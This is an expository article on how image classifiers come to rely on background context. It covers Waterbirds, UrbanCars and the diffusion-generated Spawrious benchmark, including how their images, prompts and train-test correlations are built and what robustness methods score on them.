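# Diffusion-generated image benchmarks with controlled spurious correlations between class and context

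## How a classifier comes to rely on context, and how that is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow" or "camel". It learns from labelled examples, which usually show the object's surroundings as well as the object. Most cows stand on grass, for instance, and most camels on sand. A classifier can learn to rely on the grass as well as the cow, and it may then fail on a cow that stands somewhere else. Researchers have built a family of benchmarks to measure this reliance on background. The newer ones use pictures that a text-to-image model generates from written prompts, so the designer can decide how often each class appears in front of each background. The central example is Spawrious, a collection of generated images of dogs in different landscapes.

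The class is the label the classifier has to predict. Context is everything in the image except the labelled object, such as the ground or another object nearby. A core feature is a feature of the object itself, like a camel's hump, that stays predictive when the context changes. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a class and a feature that does not define it, and this link can change after training. Its strength is how often the class appears with its associated context in the training data. For example, 95% of cows might be shown on grass.

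### Why ordinary training picks up the background

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial tagging service on photographs of cows. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an Alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for two photographs of cows by the sea. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a thought experiment in which a network trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

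The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x_i is an image, y_i is its label, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. The formula has no term for which parts of the image the classifier uses. If 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, a rule based only on the colour of the ground gets 95% of the training images right.

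The animal's shape determines the label in every training image, including the remaining 5%, yet networks trained in the ordinary way still rely on the background. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) presents this as a puzzle, because the best possible predictor for the training data doesn't need the background when a core feature determines the label completely.

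A classifier comes to rely on context partly because of the order in which it learns. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the network first uses the background to fit the majority of images, correctly and with high confidence. The loss on those images then flattens out, which leaves little gradient (the signal used to adjust the parameters) to push the network towards core features, so it memorises the few exceptions instead.

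LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a small network. Their inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether two core values differ, which no linear rule can compute. A separate spurious value equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases. The network learns the spurious value first, exponentially fast, and its growth suppresses learning of the core pair. As d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on inputs where the shortcut works and to 0 where it fails, even with roughly enough data to learn the core rule if there were no shortcut. The theorem needs an extreme correlation, with λ shrinking towards zero. For a fixed λ, the evidence is preliminary but more encouraging: the network seems to learn the core rule eventually, though it retains the shortcut. A benchmark that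 leaves a steady few percent of exceptions in its training set is probably closer to the fixed-λ case.

Simplicity can't be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) built tasks in which the core feature is simple and fully predictive and the background is only partly predictive, yet classifiers trained with ERM still used the background. They traced this to a geometric and a statistical skew that the correlation creates in the data, and showed that the linear classifiers they studied ignored the spurious feature when neither skew was present. In a digit-recognition task, they also varied the training correlation from none to complete and reversed it at test time. Accuracy fell progressively as the training correlation rose. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) also considers availability,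 which is how easily a network can extract a feature, and finds that a network may prefer a more available feature over one that predicts the label better.

### When context helps and when it hurts

Context can be useful evidence for a classifier. A distant brown shape in a meadow is more likely to be a cow than a camel, so a classifier that ignored the meadow would lose useful information. People use context too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) note in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that people react faster when an object appears where they expect it, although missing context affects their answers much less than a network's.

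Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers rely on backgrounds, using nine broad classes of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached around 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. About 35% of the test images needed their background to be classified correctly. Pasting objects onto backgrounds from random classes instead of the right class lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine-class data.

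Newer networks show the same pattern. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Removing the natural context lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. When the researchers erased the object and painted over the hole, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time. When they pasted objects into scenes from less and less related classes, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings. For a minority of backgrounds, more often human-made scenes, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. They warn against attributing the whole accuracy gap between original and pasted images to context, because scaling, insertion and leftover artefacts may also lower accuracy.

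Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds spend more time on water) from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of one class. Either kind can mislead a classifier that has to recognise the bird. If the task were to classify habitats, the classifier should rely on the water, and the bird could mislead it. A benchmark designer decides this in advance by labelling each image according to its object.

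### From average accuracy to worst-group accuracy

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new images with the same mix of contexts as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on images with a different mix. Geirhos and colleagues show why out-of-distribution accuracy is necessary. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. New images with the same layout could not reveal whether the network had learned shape or position. When they moved the shapes, accuracy fell to chance, showing that it had relied on position. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well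 a model will generalise.

A drop in accuracy out of distribution is not enough to identify the cause. Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. Its error rate was 19% on new pictures from the same locations and 41% on pictures from new locations. Unfamiliar scenery may not be the only cause, because the error rate still more than doubled, from 8% to 20%, after the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes much of the scenery. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ between locations, and researchers cannot vary one of these in field photographs while holding the others fixed.

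A finer measure groups the test images by class and context, so two animals on two backgrounds make four groups. The figures below are invented and assume a training set with a correlation strength of 95%.

| Group | Share of training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 47.5% | 99% |
| Cow on sand | 2.5% | 40% |
| Camel on sand | 47.5% | 99% |
| Camel on grass | 2.5% | 50% |

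The classifier's average accuracy is 96.3% when each group is weighted by its share of the training data, but 72% when all four groups count equally. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 40%. Large gaps also occur in practice. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ERM classifier reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water scenes.

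The table also shows what ERM optimises. Write L_g(θ) for the average loss over the n_g training images in group g. The ERM objective is then a weighted sum of group losses. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, replaces the sum with a maximum:

$$\text{ERM:}\;\; \min_{\theta} \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{GroupDRO:}\;\; \min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

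ERM weights each group in proportion to its size. Classifying every cow on sand correctly would raise the average in the table by only 1.5 points, so a classifier can do badly on that group with little effect on the average. GroupDRO instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the largest loss, however small that group is. In practice, it keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight towards groups with high loss during training. It requires a group label for every training image, but not for test images.

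GroupDRO is one of many robustness methods, which are training methods that aim to reduce reliance on spurious features. It can lose its advantage over ERM when a large network memorises its training set, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and the maximum differs little from the average. On a hair-colour task with celebrity faces, where hair colour correlates with gender, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for both ERM and GroupDRO under standard settings. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, which prevented memorisation, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

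Other robustness methods use training environments instead of group labels. Each environment is a part of the training data with its own mix of class–context pairs. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one environment stand on pasture, and 90% in another. A cow's shape predicts the label equally well in both environments, but the green background does not, so a method can search for features that predict equally well across environments. ERM pools the environments and so loses the information about how they differ.

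### Drawing class and context separately

All of this requires images in every group, including rare ones like cows on beaches. A diffusion model can supply them. Its training begins with real images. The procedure mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε to give a noisy version

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

where ᾱ_t shrinks as the step number t grows, until almost nothing but noise remains. A network learns to predict ε from x_t, a training goal that Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, derive step by step from basic properties of Gaussian distributions. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats until a picture is left. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this much cheaper by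 running the steps on a compressed version of the image and decoding the result at the end.

The prompt enters at every step. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator of this kind, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) explains, and layers inside the denoising network combine those numbers with the partly formed picture. Many generators also predict the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and blend the two predictions:

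$$\hat{\epsilon} = \hat{\epsilon}_{\text{without}} + \lambda\,(\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{with}} - \hat{\epsilon}_{\text{without}})$$

Here λ is a guidance scale, unrelated to the λ in the theorem above. At λ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and a larger λ pushes the image further towards the prompt. Since the prompt names the animal and the place separately, a designer can write "a cow on a beach" as easily as "a cow in a meadow", and can set the strength of the correlation by generating, for example, 950 images of one and 50 of the other. The same generator can then produce a test set with the pairing reversed.

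The prompt controls only what it mentions, though. Each image starts from fresh noise, so the cow on the beach is a different cow from the one in the meadow, perhaps smaller, in another pose or under harsher light. Suppose a classifier gets 40% of the cows on sand right. Its errors may arise because it takes the sand as evidence for "camel", or because the generator draws cows badly on sand. For each benchmark that follows, we therefore need to ask what a model's failures show about its use of context.

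A useful check is to train the same network again with the contexts evenly mixed and test it on the same images. If it still fails on cows on sand, the spurious correlation is not the cause. Xiao and colleagues made a similar comparison with their pasted photographs. A network trained on randomly assigned backgrounds was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds than one trained on the original images, but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Some of that gain may have come from the network getting used to pasted images, which it had also seen during training.

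## Waterbirds and UrbanCars: objects pasted onto photographs

Before text-to-image models were good enough, researchers controlled context by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it onto another. The resulting composite shows a real animal or car, and the designer decides how often each class appears in each context. The best-known benchmark of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019 to test GroupDRO.

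### How Waterbirds was made

The birds come from CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the bird. Sagawa and colleagues sorted the species into two classes. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, became "waterbirds", and all other species became "landbirds". They then used the masks to cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class has the matching background. The 4,795 training images divide into four groups:

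| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists these counts, but its table swaps "land" and "water". Sagawa and colleagues confirm that the group of 56 images is waterbirds on land.

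The correlation strength is 95% for both classes, but landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so a land background predicts the class more reliably than a water background does. Among training images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 62 to 1. Among those with a water background, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by only about 6 to 1. For a waterbird on land, both the background and the class imbalance therefore favor the wrong label.

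The test birds come from CUB's test photographs. Half of each class is on land and half on water, so the background no longer predicts the class. The even split also makes the rare groups large enough to measure accuracy on them. With the training mix, fewer than 70 of the 5,794 test birds would be waterbirds on land. The validation set, which researchers use to choose training settings, has the same even split. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training data.

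### Scores at 95% and 100% correlation

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network that had already learned from ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy depended heavily on how they trained it:

| Training | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 300 passes through the data | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |
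| Best settings found in a search | 63.7% | 91.4% |

Under standard settings, the ERM classifier got every training image right, including all 56 waterbirds on land, yet it misclassified 40% of the worst group in the test set. With the strong penalty, it could no longer memorise the exceptions and got only 35.7% of its worst training group right, which corresponds to 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy on the worst group fell to 21.3%, although its average accuracy was still 95.7%.

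GroupDRO also generalised less well from the small groups. With the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that grows as the group gets smaller:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\;\left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

C = 2 worked best on the validation set. It makes the addition about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the small group even before its loss is the largest. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. A simpler alternative, sampling all four groups equally often, reached 88.0% in the settings search.

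A network with a low score may still have learned what waterbirds look like. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises evidence that ERM already learns usable features for every group, including the small ones. Retraining only the last layer on group-balanced data removes much of the reliance on context. The problem therefore seems to be largely how much weight the last layer gives to the background.

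Some researchers remove the exceptions altogether. In the 100% version of Waterbirds, the training set has no landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land, while the test set still has all four groups. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, compared worst-group accuracy on the two versions, again with ResNet-50:

| Method | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
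|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| ERM, with all backgrounds removed | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| GroupDRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| SupER, their own method | 84.4% | 79.7% |

The second row is a useful control because Liu and colleagues trained and tested that classifier on the birds alone, so its errors cannot come from the background. Adding the backgrounds lowered ERM's score by about 21 points at 95% correlation and 37 points at 100%. Most of the extra errors at 100% therefore seem to come from context, and the birds remain recognisable.

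GroupDRO loses most of its benefit at 100% correlation because only two groups remain and each is a whole class. It can balance the classes, but it has no examples in which the background doesn't match the class. SupER gets the missing information from CLIP, which it uses to find the parts of each picture that match the word "bird", and bases its prediction on those parts.

Even a few training images that break the correlation between bird and background can make a large difference. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, removed only the 56 waterbirds on land from the training set. GroupDRO's test accuracy on that group was then 61.4%, compared with 90.6% when it was trained with those images. ERM trained without them scored 48.4% on the same group.

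### UrbanCars: a second spurious feature

In Waterbirds, the background is the only spurious feature the designers introduced, but ordinary photographs often contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to study what happens when there are two. Each image has a car in the centre, a background, and another object to the right of the car. The classifier must decide whether the car is an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a pickup truck. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects include cows and horses.

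The background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. Each class has 4,000 training images, so neither matches in about ten images per class. In the test set, neither the background nor the object predicts the class.

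Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the images where both features are wrong, so it can't show which feature a classifier relies on. Li and colleagues instead report how far accuracy falls below in-distribution accuracy in each case. The drops below are in percentage points:

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Drop: background wrong | Drop: object wrong | Drop: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
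| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, labels for both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

ERM relies on both features. Accuracy drops moderately when one is misleading, because the other still points to the right class. It falls to 28.4% when both are misleading, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which is strong evidence that ERM relies on context. If the cars were just hard to recognise, accuracy would fall only towards 50%. Unequal class sizes can't explain the result either, because the classes are balanced.

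The paper's title refers to how suppressing only one feature can make a model rely more on the other. With background labels alone, GroupDRO cut the background drop to 4.2 points, but the object drop rose to 26.9, from 11.3 in the matching ERM run. With object labels alone, the object drop nearly disappeared, but the background drop rose from 15.4 points to 31.4.

This happens because GroupDRO, when given only background labels, puts all urban cars on country backgrounds in one group, and 95% of the images in that group still have an urban object beside the car. Giving the group more weight makes the background less predictive of the class but leaves the object as predictive as before. Reliance on the object more than doubled, but worst-group accuracy alone would not show this, because accuracy on images where neither the background nor the object matches the car rose from about 29% to 39.5%.

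Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' method, reduced all three drops. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of image alteration, such as swapped backgrounds, and another layer estimates which of these layers suits a new image. The designer has to know in advance which features are spurious.

### The case against composites

Pasting often leaves visible traces. The mask covers only the bird, so a perched songbird loses its branch and may appear in midair over an ocean, with lighting that doesn't match the scene. Newer composites are edited to hide the seams. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), for instance, slightly blurs the edges of its pasted birds. Seams occur in every group, so they do not reveal the class, but they may make a bird harder to recognise or easier to find than in an ordinary photograph. Results on composites therefore may not carry over exactly to real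 photographs of gulls in forests.

Waterbirds is also a very simple task. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) criticises it for having only two classes and a spurious feature that networks learn very early in training. Some robustness methods depend on that early learning. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a classifier briefly, assumes that the images it misclassifies are those where the spurious feature is misleading, and then trains again with extra copies of those images. It reached 86.4% on Waterbirds in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

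Just Train Twice did less well on UrbanCars, where networks learn the background and the object at different times. After one pass through the data, ERM's predictions agreed with the background label on 82.6% of validation images and with the object label on 60.6%. After the second pass, agreement with the background fell to 71.2% and agreement with the object rose. When Li and colleagues based Just Train Twice on a one-pass classifier, the background drop shrank to 8.1 points but the object drop grew to 13.3. With a two-pass classifier, the background drop was 23.3 points and the object drop was 5.3.

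Another difficulty is that methods much simpler than GroupDRO can correct for unequal group sizes. Idrissi and colleagues compared several on Waterbirds, where ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 85.5%. Balancing only the two classes helped little, if at all, giving 86.1% when they sampled waterbirds more often and 82.4% when they discarded landbirds. Balancing all four groups worked better. Sampling the groups equally gave 87.6%, and discarding images until each group had 56 gave 89.1%, although that left only 224 training images. GroupDRO scored 87.1%, so its more complicated objective had no clear advantage on this dataset. Group balancing requires background labels and can't help when a group is empty, which is one reason researchers have tried to fill the small groups with diffusion-generated images.

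The ERM score of 85.5% is a problem for the benchmark. Sagawa and colleagues' best ERM result was 63.7%, almost 22 points lower, with the same basic method on the same dataset. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels even though ERM's training does not. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across Waterbirds and three other datasets. A new method's lead over ERM may therefore depend as much on how carefully its developers tuned ERM as on the method.

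There may also be little room left for improvement. Several methods in Liu and colleagues' comparison beat the 85.6% scored by the classifier trained on the birds alone, which they take as a possible sign of overfitting to the benchmark. But a method that balances the groups could legitimately exceed that score, because the bird-only classifier still learned from three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Other researchers have applied formal measures of benchmark validity to Waterbirds.

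Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that the original script looked for waterbird names as strings of letters within species names, so it labelled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds because "Western" contains "tern". CUB has an average of 29 test photographs per species, according to *AIM* (2025), so the mistake probably affects about 60 test images, or 4–5% of those labelled as waterbirds. Although a classifier can learn these wrong labels from the training set, differences of one or two points between the best methods mean little.

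### What composites control exactly

The main advantage of composites is that the object can stay identical while the context changes. If F is the picture of the bird, A its mask (1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere) and B the background, the composite and a version with a new background B′ are

$$x = A\odot F + (1-A)\odot B \qquad\qquad x' = A\odot F + (1-A)\odot B'$$

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses this to swap land for water, or water for land, behind each Waterbirds bird. The bird's position, size, appearance and outline stay fixed, so a changed prediction must come from the new background. The background can still affect how visible the bird is, since a white gull stands out less against pale sky than against dark forest. But the bird's own pixels are the same, which two separate prompts to a text-to-image model cannot guarantee.

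The same control makes groups easier to compare. In the original Waterbirds, each bird appears on only one background, so the four test groups contain different birds. *Peel, Don't Whack* built a version with a watermark as a second spurious feature and used all 5,794 test birds in each of its four test conditions. Differences in accuracy between those conditions therefore can't come from one having harder birds than another.

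Exact masks also let researchers remove the background, as Liu and colleagues did for their control, or train on birds with swapped backgrounds. Ordinary photographs rarely come with masks, so a method that needs them may be hard to use elsewhere, but rough masks may be enough for training. For *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), an annotator took a little over four hours to mark the bird in coarse patches on 287 Waterbirds images. A detector trained on those images then separated bird from background in the rest of the training set.

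## Spawrious: how its images and correlations were made

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) made the images in *Spawrious* by generating whole pictures from written prompts, which avoided the masks and visible seams of composites. The benchmark contains 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, and the classifier has to name the breed. A workshop version followed in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

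Lynch and colleagues thought the existing benchmarks were too easy or tested something else. The best methods had already reached 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92% on the hair-colour task with celebrity faces, and both tasks have only two classes. Benchmarks made of coloured digits lack realistic backgrounds. Collections of real photographs such as WILDS and MetaShift have them, but their test sets don't deliberately reverse a correlation from the training set. None of these benchmarks tied a set of classes to a set of contexts, as could happen if someone photographed several species in a savanna and several others on the tundra.

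### Six requirements

Lynch and colleagues set six requirements for a better benchmark:

| Requirement | How Spawrious meets it |
|---|---|
| Realistic images | A text-to-image model trained on real pictures |
| More than two classes | Four breeds, so guessing scores 25% |
| Classes that look alike, with variety inside each class | All classes are dogs, and fur, pose and time of day vary |
| Detailed backgrounds | Six full scenes |
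| Several training environments | Two in each split, with different mixes of breed and background |
| Several difficulty levels | Easy, Medium and Hard for each type of correlation |

The choice of dogs came from two subsets of ImageNet. Imagenette has ten classes that are easy to tell apart, while ImageWoof has ten dog breeds and is much harder. Similar classes also make the background relatively easier to learn, because a snowy field differs from a jungle more than a labrador differs from a corgi. This suits a test of shortcut learning, but some errors will be ordinary confusion between breeds.

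The difficulty levels are meant to help researchers judge whether a method's performance justifies its training time. A slow method might be worth using if it succeeds on the hard splits where faster ones fail.

### What the prompts ask for

Lynch's *spawrious*, the code released with the benchmark, contains the full script that writes the image prompts. The script fills in slots for fur, breed, pose, place and time of day, then adds a fixed list of style words such as "hyperrealistic" and "cinematic lighting". One prompt describes a brown bulldog running on a rocky mountain on a foggy day.

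The fur can be black, brown, white or unspecified, and the dog can be sitting, running or in no specified pose. The list of times of day has six entries, but "bright sunny day" appears twice. Each combination of breed and place therefore has 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 prompts, of which 60 are different, and a third of the 72 specify a bright sunny day. Each combination has 3,168 images, or 44 for each of the 72 prompts.

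The paper describes choosing these values at random, but the code goes through all 72 prompts for every breed in every place. This keeps the other factors balanced, at least in what the script requests. A classifier can't use black fur or fog to guess the breed, because the script requests each equally often for every breed. A drawback is that this balance requires unusual dogs such as white dachshunds, which probably appeared less often in the generator's training data.

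The places are more specific than their one-word names suggest:

| Name | What the prompt describes |
|---|---|
| Jungle | A jungle |
| Mountain | A rocky mountain |
| Desert | A hot, dry desert with cactuses |
| Dirt | A park with puddles, bushes and dirt |
| Beach | A dog playing fetch on a beach, with a pier and the ocean behind it |
| Snow | A snowy landscape with a cabin and a snowball |

Lynch and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of place and time of day and dropped those that looked too simple. The scenes they kept include objects as well as scenery, so a classifier that relies on the context of a snow picture might be using a cabin rather than the snow, and its score would not distinguish the two cases.

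The beach prompt also affects the dog. It is the only place prompt that includes an activity, playing fetch, which suggests a running dog, perhaps with a ball or a stick, even when the pose slot specifies a sitting one. A difference in accuracy between dogs on beaches and dogs elsewhere could therefore come partly from pose, which is part of the object, not the context.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* takes a different approach with its vehicle benchmark, Spurious Vehicles. Its prompts specify consistent framing and viewing angles, so the vehicles should differ less from one setting to another, though they also vary less overall. The benchmark has 4,096 images made with a newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell, with 256 for each combination of four vehicle types and four settings.

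### Generating and filtering the images

The Spawrious script sends each prompt to Stable Diffusion v1.4, which takes 100 denoising steps to produce an image. The script also supplies a negative prompt, which is a list of things to avoid. This one includes humans, cartoons, blur, extra limbs and multiple subjects. In the guidance formula from the first section, the prediction for the negative prompt replaces the prediction without a prompt:

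$$\hat{\epsilon} = \hat{\epsilon}_{\text{negative}} + \lambda\,(\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{prompt}} - \hat{\epsilon}_{\text{negative}})$$

Each generation step moves the image towards the prompt and away from the terms listed in the negative prompt. Spawrious uses the same negative prompt for all breeds and places, so it adds no deliberate difference between groups.

Stable Diffusion sometimes leaves out the dog specified in the prompt. The script therefore uses a model called ViT-GPT2 to write a short caption for each image, and checks the caption for the word "dog". If any caption in a batch of four lacks the word, or a separate filter detects unsuitable content, the script discards all four images and retries the prompt. If 10% of images failed the caption check, for example, about 66% of batches would pass it.

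The word has to match exactly. A caption that mentions only "dogs" fails, which probably removes some pictures with several animals in them.

The caption check doesn't cover the breed or the background. If the script prompts for a corgi in snow and the caption describes a dog standing in a field, the image passes, even if it shows a labrador on grass. According to a comment in the code, the filter checks keywords for both the object and the background, but the script gives it only the keyword "dog". Adding "snow" to the list wouldn't fix this, because the filter accepts any caption that contains at least one of the keywords.

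The labels record the breed and background specified in the script, which may differ from what the image shows. Wrong breeds limit the accuracy a classifier can reach. If 3% of the dogs in a test group belonged to another breed, a classifier that recognised every dog correctly would score only 97% on that group. The correlation also weakens when backgrounds are wrong. If 5% of the supposed desert images showed some other place, a nominal correlation strength of 97% would be about 92%.

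Later checks suggest that most of the images are usable. *Automated Background Swapping* used SAM 3, a model that outlines named objects, to find the dog in each picture. It failed on fewer than 0.1% of them, generally because the dog was tiny and hard to make out. The paper also tested CLIP without training it on Spawrious. CLIP identified the right breed in 92–97% of the test images, depending on the split, so most of the dogs must be recognisable. This isn't a fully independent check of the breeds, however, because this version of CLIP and Stable Diffusion were both trained on the LAION collections of captioned web images and may share some mistakes about what a breed looks like.

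Four breeds in six places make 24 groups. With 3,168 images per group, a complete set has 76,032 images and two sets have 152,064. Lynch's code uses a different set for each training environment in the one-to-one splits, so no image appears in both environments. The many-to-many splits use only one of the two sets.

### One-to-one correlations

Lynch and colleagues call a correlated feature spurious if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class, so by their definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on the classifier as well as the data. They call it harmful if it can make the classifier predict a class when no object of that class is present. Spawrious tests whether the background can override the dog in the picture. It doesn't test directly for harmful features, because every picture is supposed to contain a dog.

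The formal definitions describe only the data. Let S be the background and Y the breed. A dataset poses a one-to-one (O2O) challenge if, for some background s and breed c,

$$\text{corr}_{\text{train}}\big(\mathbb{1}[S=s],\,\mathbb{1}[Y=c]\big) > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{corr}_{\text{test}}\big(\mathbb{1}[S=s],\,\mathbb{1}[Y=c]\big) < 0$$

Here 𝟙[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In other words, the background makes the breed more likely in training and less likely in the test. The definition sets no minimum strength, so a change from 0.01 to −0.01 would qualify.

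The actual splits have much stronger correlations. Each breed has its own background, which no other breed has in training, and all four breeds also share one further background. In the first training environment, 97% of each breed's images have its own background and 3% have the shared one. In the second, the shares are 87% and 13%. Liu and colleagues list the counts for each breed:

| | Own background | Shared background |
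|---|---|---|
| First environment | 3,072 | 96 |
| Second environment | 2,756 | 412 |
| Both together | 5,828 | 508 |

ERM pools the two environments, so it trains at a correlation strength of about 92%.

To turn these percentages into correlations, write m for the share of a breed's images that have its own background. The four breeds are equally common, so a random training image shows a bulldog with probability 1/4. In O2O-Easy, where the bulldog's own background is the desert, an image shows a bulldog in the desert with probability m/4. No other breed appears there, so the probability of a desert background is also m/4. The correlation between the two is

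$$\rho = \frac{\frac{m}{4}-\frac{m}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{4}}{\sqrt{\frac{m}{4}\left(1-\frac{m}{4}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{4}}} = \sqrt{\frac{3m}{4-m}}$$

This gives 0.98 for m = 0.97 and 0.91 for m = 0.87. The shared background has a correlation of zero with every breed.

In the test set, bulldogs never stand in the desert, and a quarter of the images have a desert background because another breed stands there. The correlation becomes

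$$\rho_{\text{test}} = \frac{0-\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{4}}{\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{4}} = -\frac{1}{3}$$

A value of −0.33 is the lowest possible when the breed and the background each make up a quarter of the images, so it does not indicate a weak reversal. A value of −1 would require every dog except the bulldogs to be in the desert.

The effect is clearer for an imaginary classifier that ignores the dog. It predicts the breed associated with each background in training and guesses when it sees the shared background:

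| Data | Correlation between a breed and its own background | Accuracy from the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0.98 | 97.8% |
| Second environment | 0.91 | 90.3% |
| Both together | 0.95 | 94.0% |
| Fully reversed test | −0.33 | 0% |

As with UrbanCars, a score well below guessing, which is 25% here, would be strong evidence of reliance on the background.

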